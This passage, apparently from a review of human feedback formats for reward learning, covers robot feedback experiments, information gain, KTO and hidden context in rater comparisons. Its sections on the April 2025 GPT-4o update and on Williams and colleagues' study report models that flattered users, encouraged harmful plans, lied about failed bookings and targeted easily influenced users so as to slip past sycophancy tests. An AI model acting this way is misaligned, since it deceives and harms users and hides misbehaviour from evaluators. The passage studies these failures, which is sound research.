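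That conclusion needs some caution. The third group answered everything the second group did and also wrote a description, so it is hard to see why they would take less time. With only 12 people in each group, the third may have included faster workers, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that writing descriptions takes no extra time.

The extra pairs are also reliable only if the differences a person leaves unmentioned don't matter. Suppose the owner of the laptop compares two deliveries and says the first was better because it was faster. The second kept slightly further from the laptop, but the owner didn't think this worth mentioning. The method would treat the difference in distance as irrelevant, which is reasonable if it is a few centimetres. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that the feature never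 matters.

### Misread words

A robot can interpret a push with geometry, but it needs a trained model to interpret words. Yang and colleagues tested in two simulated settings whether their model could match a sentence to the right direction of change between two attempts. The model was wrong about one time in six. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn travellers' descriptions of their preferred flights into a list of relevant features. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice because descriptions can be ambiguous. Newer language models should make fewer such mistakes, but the robot's system also has to connect the words to what its cameras and joint sensors record.

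These errors tend to repeat, unlike a rater's occasional slips. If a model takes "keep it away from him" to refer to the wrong person, it will probably do so every time, and repeating the comment won't help. The mistake then enters the training data as if it were the person's own preference. With a plain comparison, the person did make the recorded choice, though the learner may misjudge the reason for it.

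People can catch some misreadings if they see the result. In another part of the study by Yang and colleagues, participants watched the robot's next attempt after each comment and could continue for up to ten rounds until they were satisfied. The raters who marked texts could not check the rewrites in this way. Asking them to choose between the original reply and the finished rewrite would require more reading, but it would record their preference instead of assuming it.

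## Six feedback types tested in the same environments

Formats are hard to compare across the experiments so far because the tasks and learning algorithms usually changed along with the format. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types of feedback, all generated by a program, in the same ten environments, with similar numbers of answers and the same reward model design.

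### The six types

| Type | What the person gives | What the reward model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one clip | The score |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Which clip wins |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour | That the expert clip beats random behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a clip, from the same starting point | That the new version beats the original |
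| Description | A score for a group of similar moments | The score for a typical moment in the group |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Which group's typical moment wins |

In the cup example, a description could give a low score to every moment when the cup is above the laptop.

In six of the environments, a simulated robot has to move forward (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid). In another, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. In the last three, a car merges into traffic, follows a motorway or crosses a roundabout. For each environment, Metz and colleagues collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from systems at different stages of training.

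The program computed its feedback from the true reward. For ratings, it divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands. For comparisons, it picked the clip with the higher total and skipped pairs with nearly equal totals. For corrections, it reset the simulator to the start of a clip, ran four expert systems from there, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original. For demonstrations, it used the same expert clips without the originals. For descriptions, it sorted all moments into 10,000 groups and averaged the true reward in each.

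Metz and colleagues then added errors of comparable size to every type of feedback. They shifted ratings and descriptions at random and altered the movements in demonstrations. For comparisons, they randomly changed the two totals and reversed the comparison if the order of the totals changed, so most of the reversed comparisons were between options with similar totals.

### Which types worked best

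When the feedback had no errors, some types produced behaviour as good as the experts' in three environments. On Swimmer and Ant, the learned rewards did much worse than the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations worked best on Swimmer. In every environment, at least one other type matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF.

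The success of descriptions owes a lot to how the program produced them. Each group contained about 50 moments on average, so 10,000 descriptions gave the reward model approximately the true reward at 10,000 points. A rating gave it one rough number for 50 steps, and it had to infer how much each step contributed. A person could hardly match the program, since a typical moment was an average of joint positions, speeds and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

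The rewards learned from most feedback types correlated closely with the true reward on the six moving robots. The exceptions were demonstrations and corrections, because that feedback came from expert behaviour rather than from the true reward. A close correlation didn't guarantee good behaviour, though. Ant performed poorly even though its learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, while on Humanoid the correlations were lower and some robots came close to the experts. A designer who checks only how well a reward model predicts held-out answers could therefore choose the wrong feedback type.

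As noise in the feedback increased, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. The trained robots were often less sensitive to noise than the reward models were. Moderate noise sometimes improved the robots' behaviour, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar clips.

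When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of answers, comparisons did relatively well, but ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test may have been unfair to them, because the program had used the full dataset to set the bands and groups. Still, 10,000 answers is a lot. A person would take about 14 hours to give them at five seconds each, and the 2017 robot experiments needed only 700 comparisons per task.

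### What combining types added

Metz and colleagues also trained robots on the average of all six learned rewards. On HalfCheetah, the combination did as well as the best single feedback type. On Walker2d, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse.

An earlier trial on HalfCheetah, with simpler reward models, suggests one reason. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and adding them to a combination lowered its performance. Averaging helps when the types make different mistakes, but it gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one.

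In a second version, Metz and colleagues gave each feedback type less weight where its reward model's predictions were uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how much the predictions differed between parts of the model trained slightly differently. This doesn't measure how reliable the answers were, because if people consistently misunderstand a question, all the parts can predict the same wrong reward.

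### What simulated answers leave out

The experiment used a similar number of answers for each feedback type, but people would need very different amounts of time to give them. Scoring a clip takes seconds, while most people may be unable to steer a simulated Humanoid well for 50 steps. Ranking the six types by results per hour could produce quite a different order.

The simulated errors were also simpler than human ones. Metz and colleagues note that their method may underestimate errors from wrong clicks and misunderstandings, which can reverse even an obvious comparison. They also tried rating each clip by how far it fell short of what an expert would achieve, since people often judge behaviour against their expectations. For the moving robots, these ratings were almost the same as those based on the true reward.

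The experiment's most important limitation for studying expressiveness is that the program never had to convey a preference that its format couldn't express. All six types of feedback came from the same reward function or from experts trained on it, and that function scored each step separately, as the reward models did. A real owner might want the robot to wash its gripper before touching food, or might reject both clips. The experiment can show how well each format conveys a preference that fits the reward model, but not how often people have preferences that don't fit.

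### Whether people feel they can say what they mean

So far, expressiveness has meant the range of preferences a feedback format can distinguish. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the word to mean whether users feel the feedback lets them communicate what they intend. In their framework, based on a survey of 141 papers, this perception depends on the task and on the user's knowledge and aims. A simple format may feel adequate for telling a robot to load the dishwasher, but not for guiding a model that writes stories.

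Feedback can be expressive in one of these senses but not the other. A comment box feels expressive even if the learner ignores most of what people type. A choice between no delivery and a gamble with a small chance of a spill can reveal how bad the spill is, but the person choosing may feel unable to explain anything.

To measure perceived expressiveness, the framework suggests asking people how satisfied they are, offering several formats and recording which ones people choose, or counting how often people add comments of their own. One hypothesis in the framework is that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive than scores or comparisons, especially when the robot is unskilled or the person is an expert.

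In their study of the coffee-carrying robot, Merker and colleagues asked participants whether they could express what the robot needed to learn. They expected this to be easier when the robot explained what it was unsure about. The allowed answers were the same with and without explanations, so the question measures how well participants felt they could communicate, separately from how many options they had.

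People may also answer less consistently in wider formats. The 2024 framework suggests that consistency probably improves when the options are fewer and more distinct. But Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adding an "about the same" option to comparisons made them easier for users and reduced the number of answers the robot needed.

### Estimating reliability for each format

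When answers in different formats conflict, the learner has to decide which to trust. In the general choice formula, the coefficient β represents reliability, and Ghosal and colleagues set it separately for each format.

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the laptop's owner values the long way round at 10 and the short way over the laptop at 6, or the reverse. The owner picks the long way in a comparison, but steers the arm over the laptop in a demonstration because the controls are awkward. If the robot uses β = 1 for both formats, the two answers cancel out and the probabilities stay equal. If it uses β = 1 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, the odds that the owner prefers the long way are exp(4 − 0.4) to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent.

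To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward function, asked them to answer as if it were their own, and found the β that made their answers most likely. In simulations, 20 answers per format were enough for a good estimate. The method is harder to use outside an experiment because people have to adopt somebody else's preferences.

A proof in the paper shows why overestimating β is so harmful. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β · Δ). For a mistake that loses 4 points, this limit is 0.67 at β = 0.1 but only 0.02 at β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 therefore almost rules out the true reward after one such mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes.

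Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect as regret, where 0 means the learned reward leads to the best behaviour and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. In one test, a simulated person gave demonstrations while undervaluing later rewards and paying too much attention to the most intense moments. Assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37. Estimating β reduced this to 0.11, close to the 0.05 achieved with a perfect model of the person's biases. But estimating β did not help when the simulated person was too optimistic about outcomes, because no value of β describes that mistake well.

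Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a small grid world. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult by using a marker that kept sliding and had to be steered six times a second. Estimating β significantly improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which format to ask for, because the estimates helped it avoid the format people found hard.

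Which format is more informative can depend on how reliable people are. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of routes, and in simulations it carried more information than a choice between two when people were reliable. When people acted almost at random, comparisons were more informative, even with the same β for both formats. An unreliable demonstrator usually ends up on a route that reveals little, whereas in a comparison the system can offer two routes that make the choice informative. A narrow format can therefore increase the information in each answer as well as save time.

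This qualifies a common recommendation to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that this order yields at least as much information as any other when the robot chooses its comparisons by information gain. The proof doesn't show that demonstrations are worth collecting from someone who finds them difficult.

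### Information per second

The information gain of a question is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. In bits, it is

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

where H measures uncertainty and the average runs over the reward functions the robot considers possible. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high if the person would find the question hard even with a settled preference. Two identical clips show why both terms matter. The robot has no idea which one the person will pick, but neither does the person, so the gain is zero.

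A designer can choose between formats by dividing each format's expected gain by its expected cost, which Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured in seconds. If a comparison gives 1 useful bit in 5 seconds and a written correction gives 3 useful bits in 30 seconds, the comparison gives twice as many useful bits per second.

| | Comparison | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | 0.2 | 0.1 |
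| Bits in one minute | 12 | 6 |
| Questions needed for 12 bits | 12 | 4 |
| Bits per second if the person waits 20 seconds before each question | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The comparison is twice as fast as the correction when the person can answer without a break. But if the robot needs time to prepare each question, the correction is faster once the wait exceeds 7.5 seconds. If people pick the wrong clip in 11 per cent of comparisons, an answer that could have carried one bit carries only half a bit, and the two formats are equally fast even without a wait.

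In the word-labelling task, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' system chose the type of question by the expected information gain, in bits per second. This reduced the estimated learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with asking only for labels.

### Systems that choose the format themselves

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, presented the first algorithm that chooses between types of feedback, such as demonstrations, preferences and corrections, by their information gain. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* adds the chance of getting an answer and the effort it takes. The robot already knows its task and has to learn which side effects to avoid. It groups similar situations, asks more questions about the groups where its predictions were wrong, and picks the format with the highest value of

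p(f) / [G(f) · cost(f)] + √(log t / n(f))

Here p(f) is the chance that the person answers in format f, t is the current round number, and n(f) is the number of times the person has used that format. The second term makes the robot try formats it has rarely used. The paper calls G(f) information gain, but G(f) measures the gap that remains after training between people's answers and the robot's predictions, so a smaller value is better. A weakness of this measure is that the gap can be small either when a format taught the robot a lot or when its answers contained nothing new.

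In four simulated settings, the adaptive method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives, or better. In one, a robot had to travel through a city while crossing as little grass as possible, especially where there were puddles. The average travel cost was 36 for a robot that ignored the grass, 49 for the adaptive method, and 51 for a robot that knew all the penalties. A method based on the work of Ghosal and colleagues had a lower travel cost than the adaptive method, at 40, but caused more damage.

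Corrections needed the fewest answers of any single format, but they required constant supervision. Combining formats generally helped, though the best order depended on the task. A robot that had to push a box did better with limited feedback if people demonstrated safe actions before correcting it, but the opposite order worked better when the robot had to avoid breaking vases.

Some formats lost information that matters for safety. When people ranked two unsafe actions, the system marked the one they preferred as acceptable. When they rejected an action without saying how severe the damage was, the system recorded the damage as severe, even if it was mild. Only the formats that asked people to state the severity could avoid this second error.

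The experiments assumed that people always answer correctly and that the robot starts with an accurate estimate of how much effort each format takes. They did not test either assumption with human participants. A wrong estimate of effort could easily change which format the robot chooses.

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a comparison method for robots that can ask either what a person prefers or how to perform a skill. The method weighs the information from each question against the burden of asking it, but assumes the most helpful possible answer, which may make some questions look better than they are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds demonstrations especially powerful when the robot can collect only a few pieces of feedback. That advantage is measured per piece of feedback,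 so it could disappear if demonstrations take much longer to give than other types.

Some bits don't help with the decision being made. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) considers a company choosing which items to send. Its measure counts only information about items close to the cutoff for sending. Under one model of customers' answers, choosing a format by this measure came within 3 per cent of the best available format. In the cup example, the useful information is whether a spill matters more than nine times as much as a delivery. Hundreds of comparisons between good deliveries could supply many bits without answering that question.

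Choosing by information gain can also miss a preference, because the robot calculates the gain only over the reward functions it considers possible. If none of them includes the child who sometimes sits at the desk, the robot calculates that a comment box would reveal nothing about the child and would only take more time. It will then keep choosing quick comparisons, although the person could have raised the problem in the comment box. A designer can avoid this by keeping one open-ended format available at all times, whatever the robot calculates.

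## Thumbs up or down: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each reply. This two-level rating scale costs the developer almost nothing because people rate replies while using the product. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

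### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

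| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (New York Times, 2025). The article reports that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

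OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to try some updates on volunteers first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

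### What OpenAI established and what it thought likely

OpenAI states as fact that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

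Changes that look harmless individually can add up to a problem. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.4 more than a flattering one, and two changes each give the flattering reply an extra 0.3. The honest reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 with both. Testing the changes separately would therefore miss the problem.

OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward by retraining the model with every change except that one, but it mentions no such experiment in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal review reached a more definite conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

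The April reward can't explain all the flattery, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training its models, so they may have contributed to the earlier problem too.

### What one click cannot say

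A thumbs-up shows that a user liked something about the reply or the conversation. Developers often want more information, but a richer feedback format helps only if the user has it.

| What the developer wants to know | Could the user say it in a richer format? |
|---|---|
| Which part of the reply the user liked | Yes, by marking a passage or writing a comment |
| Whether the answer was true | Only if the user can check it, for example by running the code |
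| Whether it harmed the user later | Not at the time, but perhaps in answer to a later question |
| Whether it harmed somebody else | Only if the user finds out and is willing to report it |

Someone who asks a medical question usually doesn't know the answer. They could rate the reply out of 100 or write a page about it without noticing that the dose is wrong. Comparing two replies wouldn't necessarily help, since they might prefer the one that wrongly reassures them. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a doctor, an automatic check or a separate judgement of harm.

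In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found evidence of this problem in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

When the conversation showed that harm had already happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, gave far fewer. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but they may reward responses that cause harm users haven't noticed.

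This evidence is limited because the classifier made mistakes, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harm, choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common harmful replies were, so using the model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

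### Training on simulated approval

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested this kind of feedback under controlled conditions, which the update lacked. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, other language models generated the users' reactions, and training made well-received replies more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

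| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Say that it worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

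At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of easily influenced users in the therapy chats to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved well with nearly everyone else. It also did this when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

Such a small share can be enough if the model can tell these users from the rest. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan raises the reward by 1 with an easily influenced user and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. If 2 per cent of users are easily influenced, encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only that 2 per cent raises it by 0.02.

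The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chats, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a subtler manipulation, discouraging people from booking at all.

General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage. When only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the model's scores were no worse than before training. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised might therefore miss a model that flatters only certain people, even if they catch one that flatters everybody.

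The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues admit that this was unrealistic for the advice task, but argue that a real system would need only a small minority of such users to learn harmful behaviour. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What happened with real users

Meta has since run a similar experiment on its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users could press on a message and add a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million user prompts each, varying only the weight of the heart reward.

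| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

This experiment isolates the effect of the user signal, which OpenAI's accounts could not do. Giving hearts more weight made the chatbot more popular but lowered its helpfulness score. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply while the user was still writing.

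The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. But it predicted popularity very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores to decide which versions to release, but only together with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

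### The case for cheap signals

Developers still have good reasons to use clicks. Users judge replies to questions they wanted answered, while paid raters follow written guidelines and have no stake in the conversations they judge. For example, a programmer who has just run the suggested code knows whether it works. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

The volume of feedback is also very large. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of users give explicit feedback such as thumbs. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 1 per cent would be 5 million people. But each message provides very little information. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, knowing whether a message got one is worth at most 0.011 bits on average. A million messages would then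 provide about as much information as 11,400 one-bit comparisons, with no raters to pay.

Ordinary RLHF needs two replies to the same prompt, whereas a thumb applies to a single reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues developed a training method for such labels in *KTO* (2024), and Williams and colleagues used it in their experiment. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each reply y to a prompt x, the method calculates

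r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Value of a good reply = λ_D · σ(β · (r − z₀))

Value of a bad reply = λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − r))

Here π is the probability that the model gives the reply, and π_ref is the same probability before training, so a positive r means that training has made the reply more likely. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far training has shifted the model overall. σ is the logistic function, and the coefficient β controls how quickly the value levels off. Maximising the value makes good replies more likely relative to the reference point and bad ones less likely.

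The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. With one good label for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to between 10 and 15 and λ_U to 1. A developer who cares most about avoiding harm could give bad labels more influence instead.

The value levels off at both ends, so replies far from the reference point have little effect on training. When β · (r − z₀) is 5 or −5, a reply has about one thirty-eighth of the influence it would have at zero. This protects the model from accidental clicks, but it could also mean that a rare, correct complaint about a reply the model strongly favours has almost no effect.

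To compare KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs, the researchers split each existing pair into a "good" reply and a "bad" one. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it could still match DPO after they discarded 90 per cent of the good replies. In another test, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. The KTO model's replies then beat the reference replies 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO, a difference that could be due to chance.

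Han and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on single labels was only 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on pairs. But the labels in these tests came from datasets of compared or ranked replies. The results show that a model can learn well from unpaired labels, but not that a user's thumbs up or down is as reliable as a rater's comparison.

KTO also can't correct a preference that most users share. When people disagree about a reply, KTO normally favours the majority, so it would reinforce flattery that most users enjoy. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the method to models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word.

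### Written complaints and mouse movements

Users also give feedback when they reply to a chatbot, for example by pointing out a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested how useful such comments are. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations and created 2,000 more by planting errors in good replies. Two language models then tried to improve each reply, once with the feedback and once without. When only the version written with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge compared the two versions without seeing the user's comment.

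| Replies and model | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge chose the version that solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 cases |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 cases |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 cases |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% of 574 cases |

The judge could also declare a tie, so when it missed the better version, it hadn't always chosen the worse one. Still, a developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless. The results for planted errors are more trustworthy than those for real conversations. An AI system decided whether each problem had been solved, and its agreement with human checks, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations.

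Written comments can tell a developer what was wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. But the developer has to separate mistakes from personal tastes, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model for this, and it classified only 48 per cent of the comments as applying to everyone asking the same question.

Recording mouse movements requires no extra effort from users. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through a webcam, the gaze of 59 crowd workers, who asked language models 1,336 questions. For 695 of these questions, the workers compared two replies side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted their choices correctly about 55 per cent of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent, and the mouse contributed more than the gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long replies. Training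 eight language models on these predictions improved reply quality nearly three times as much as training on predictions from text alone.

The 64 per cent may be too high, because the researchers used the whole dataset to choose the 50 most useful features before testing the predictions. Mouse movements may show which reply held a user's attention but, like thumbs, they don't show whether it was true. Nor does how often people come back to a chatbot, a measure on which the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well.

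## Judging helpfulness and harm together or separately

A thumbs-up combines everything a rater thinks about a reply into one judgment, and so does an answer to "Which reply is better?" Suppose someone asks a chatbot which tools they need to cut down a stop sign. One reply lists the tools, and another refuses. A rater who cares most about doing what the user asked picks the list, while one who worries about car crashes picks the refusal. The same rater might even choose differently on different days. The dataset records only which reply won, so the learning algorithm has no information about which criterion the rater used.

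Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. Stated amounts helped with trade-offs between prompts, but here the conflict is within a single reply.

### How pooled answers can put a harmful reply first

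Suppose there are three possible replies to the stop-sign question. The rater judges only helpfulness in 70 per cent of comparisons and only harm in the other 30 per cent. When two replies are equally good by that criterion, the rater picks one at random.

| Reply | Reward for helpfulness | Reward for avoiding harm | Average reward | Average chance of beating another reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
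| Lists the tools | 10 | −100 | −23 | 70% |
| Refuses, but explains how to report a badly placed sign | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 57.5% |
| Refuses without explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% |

The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks the options in order of their Borda counts. In this example, the fitted reward model scores the list 0.37 above the helpful refusal, and the helpful refusal 1.06 above the bare refusal. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to list the tools, although that reply has by far the worst average reward.

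As with the ranking of spills, the raters would give the same answers if the harm were worth −1 instead of −100, but the list would then have the best average reward, at 6.7. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from pooled comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it receives.

Pooling preserves this order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, for example because all raters are a little erratic. With helpfulness and harm, the disagreement centers on risky replies, so this condition fails.

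The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants the chatbot to list the tools can claim to prefer the bare refusal to the helpful one, which lowers the score of the helpful refusal, the list's main rival.

### Predicting a spread instead of one number

In the example, raters prefer the list to each refusal 70 per cent of the time, although they clearly prefer the helpful refusal to the bare one. A single score per reply can't reproduce this pattern. The fitted scores predict that the list beats the helpful refusal 59 per cent of the time and the bare one 81 per cent. A reward that varies widely from one comparison to the next fits much better, because whether the list wins then depends mostly on the rater's criterion.

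Distributional preference learning uses this idea. One version predicts an average reward μ and a variance v for each reply. The probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is then

P(a ≻ b) = Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(vₐ + v_b)]

where Φ is the normal probability function, as in the Thurstone model. Another version divides the reward scale into evenly spaced levels and predicts a probability for each. In both, the spread represents disagreement between contexts and not a shortage of data, so it can remain however many answers people give.

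To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in reward that comes from differences between the replies' averages. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the normal version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers pooled the two without labels, which showed that the method could detect the conflict without being told which judgments were which.

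They then gave several reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe reply and one harmful one.

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness answers only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness answers only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
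| Ordinary, pooled answers | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over levels, pooled answers, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of rewards didn't help until the researchers used it cautiously, comparing replies by a low percentile instead of the average. Suppose the list of tools has an average reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the refusal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The list's 1st percentile is about −5 and the refusal's is about −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher by that measure. The experiment tested only which replies the reward models scored higher, so a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

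This caution can also penalise good replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students, but a minority badly need this information. Replies about the grants would have a wide spread because a few people value them so much. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its 1st percentile would be low even if nobody had a serious objection. The version with separate reward levels suits such cases better because it can represent a lopsided spread.

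### Asking two questions about every pair

A designer can also avoid this hidden context by asking about each criterion separately. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and labeled it safe or harmful. They then judged separately which reply in each pair was more helpful and which was less harmful. This way, a rater could record that the list of tools was both more helpful and more harmful.

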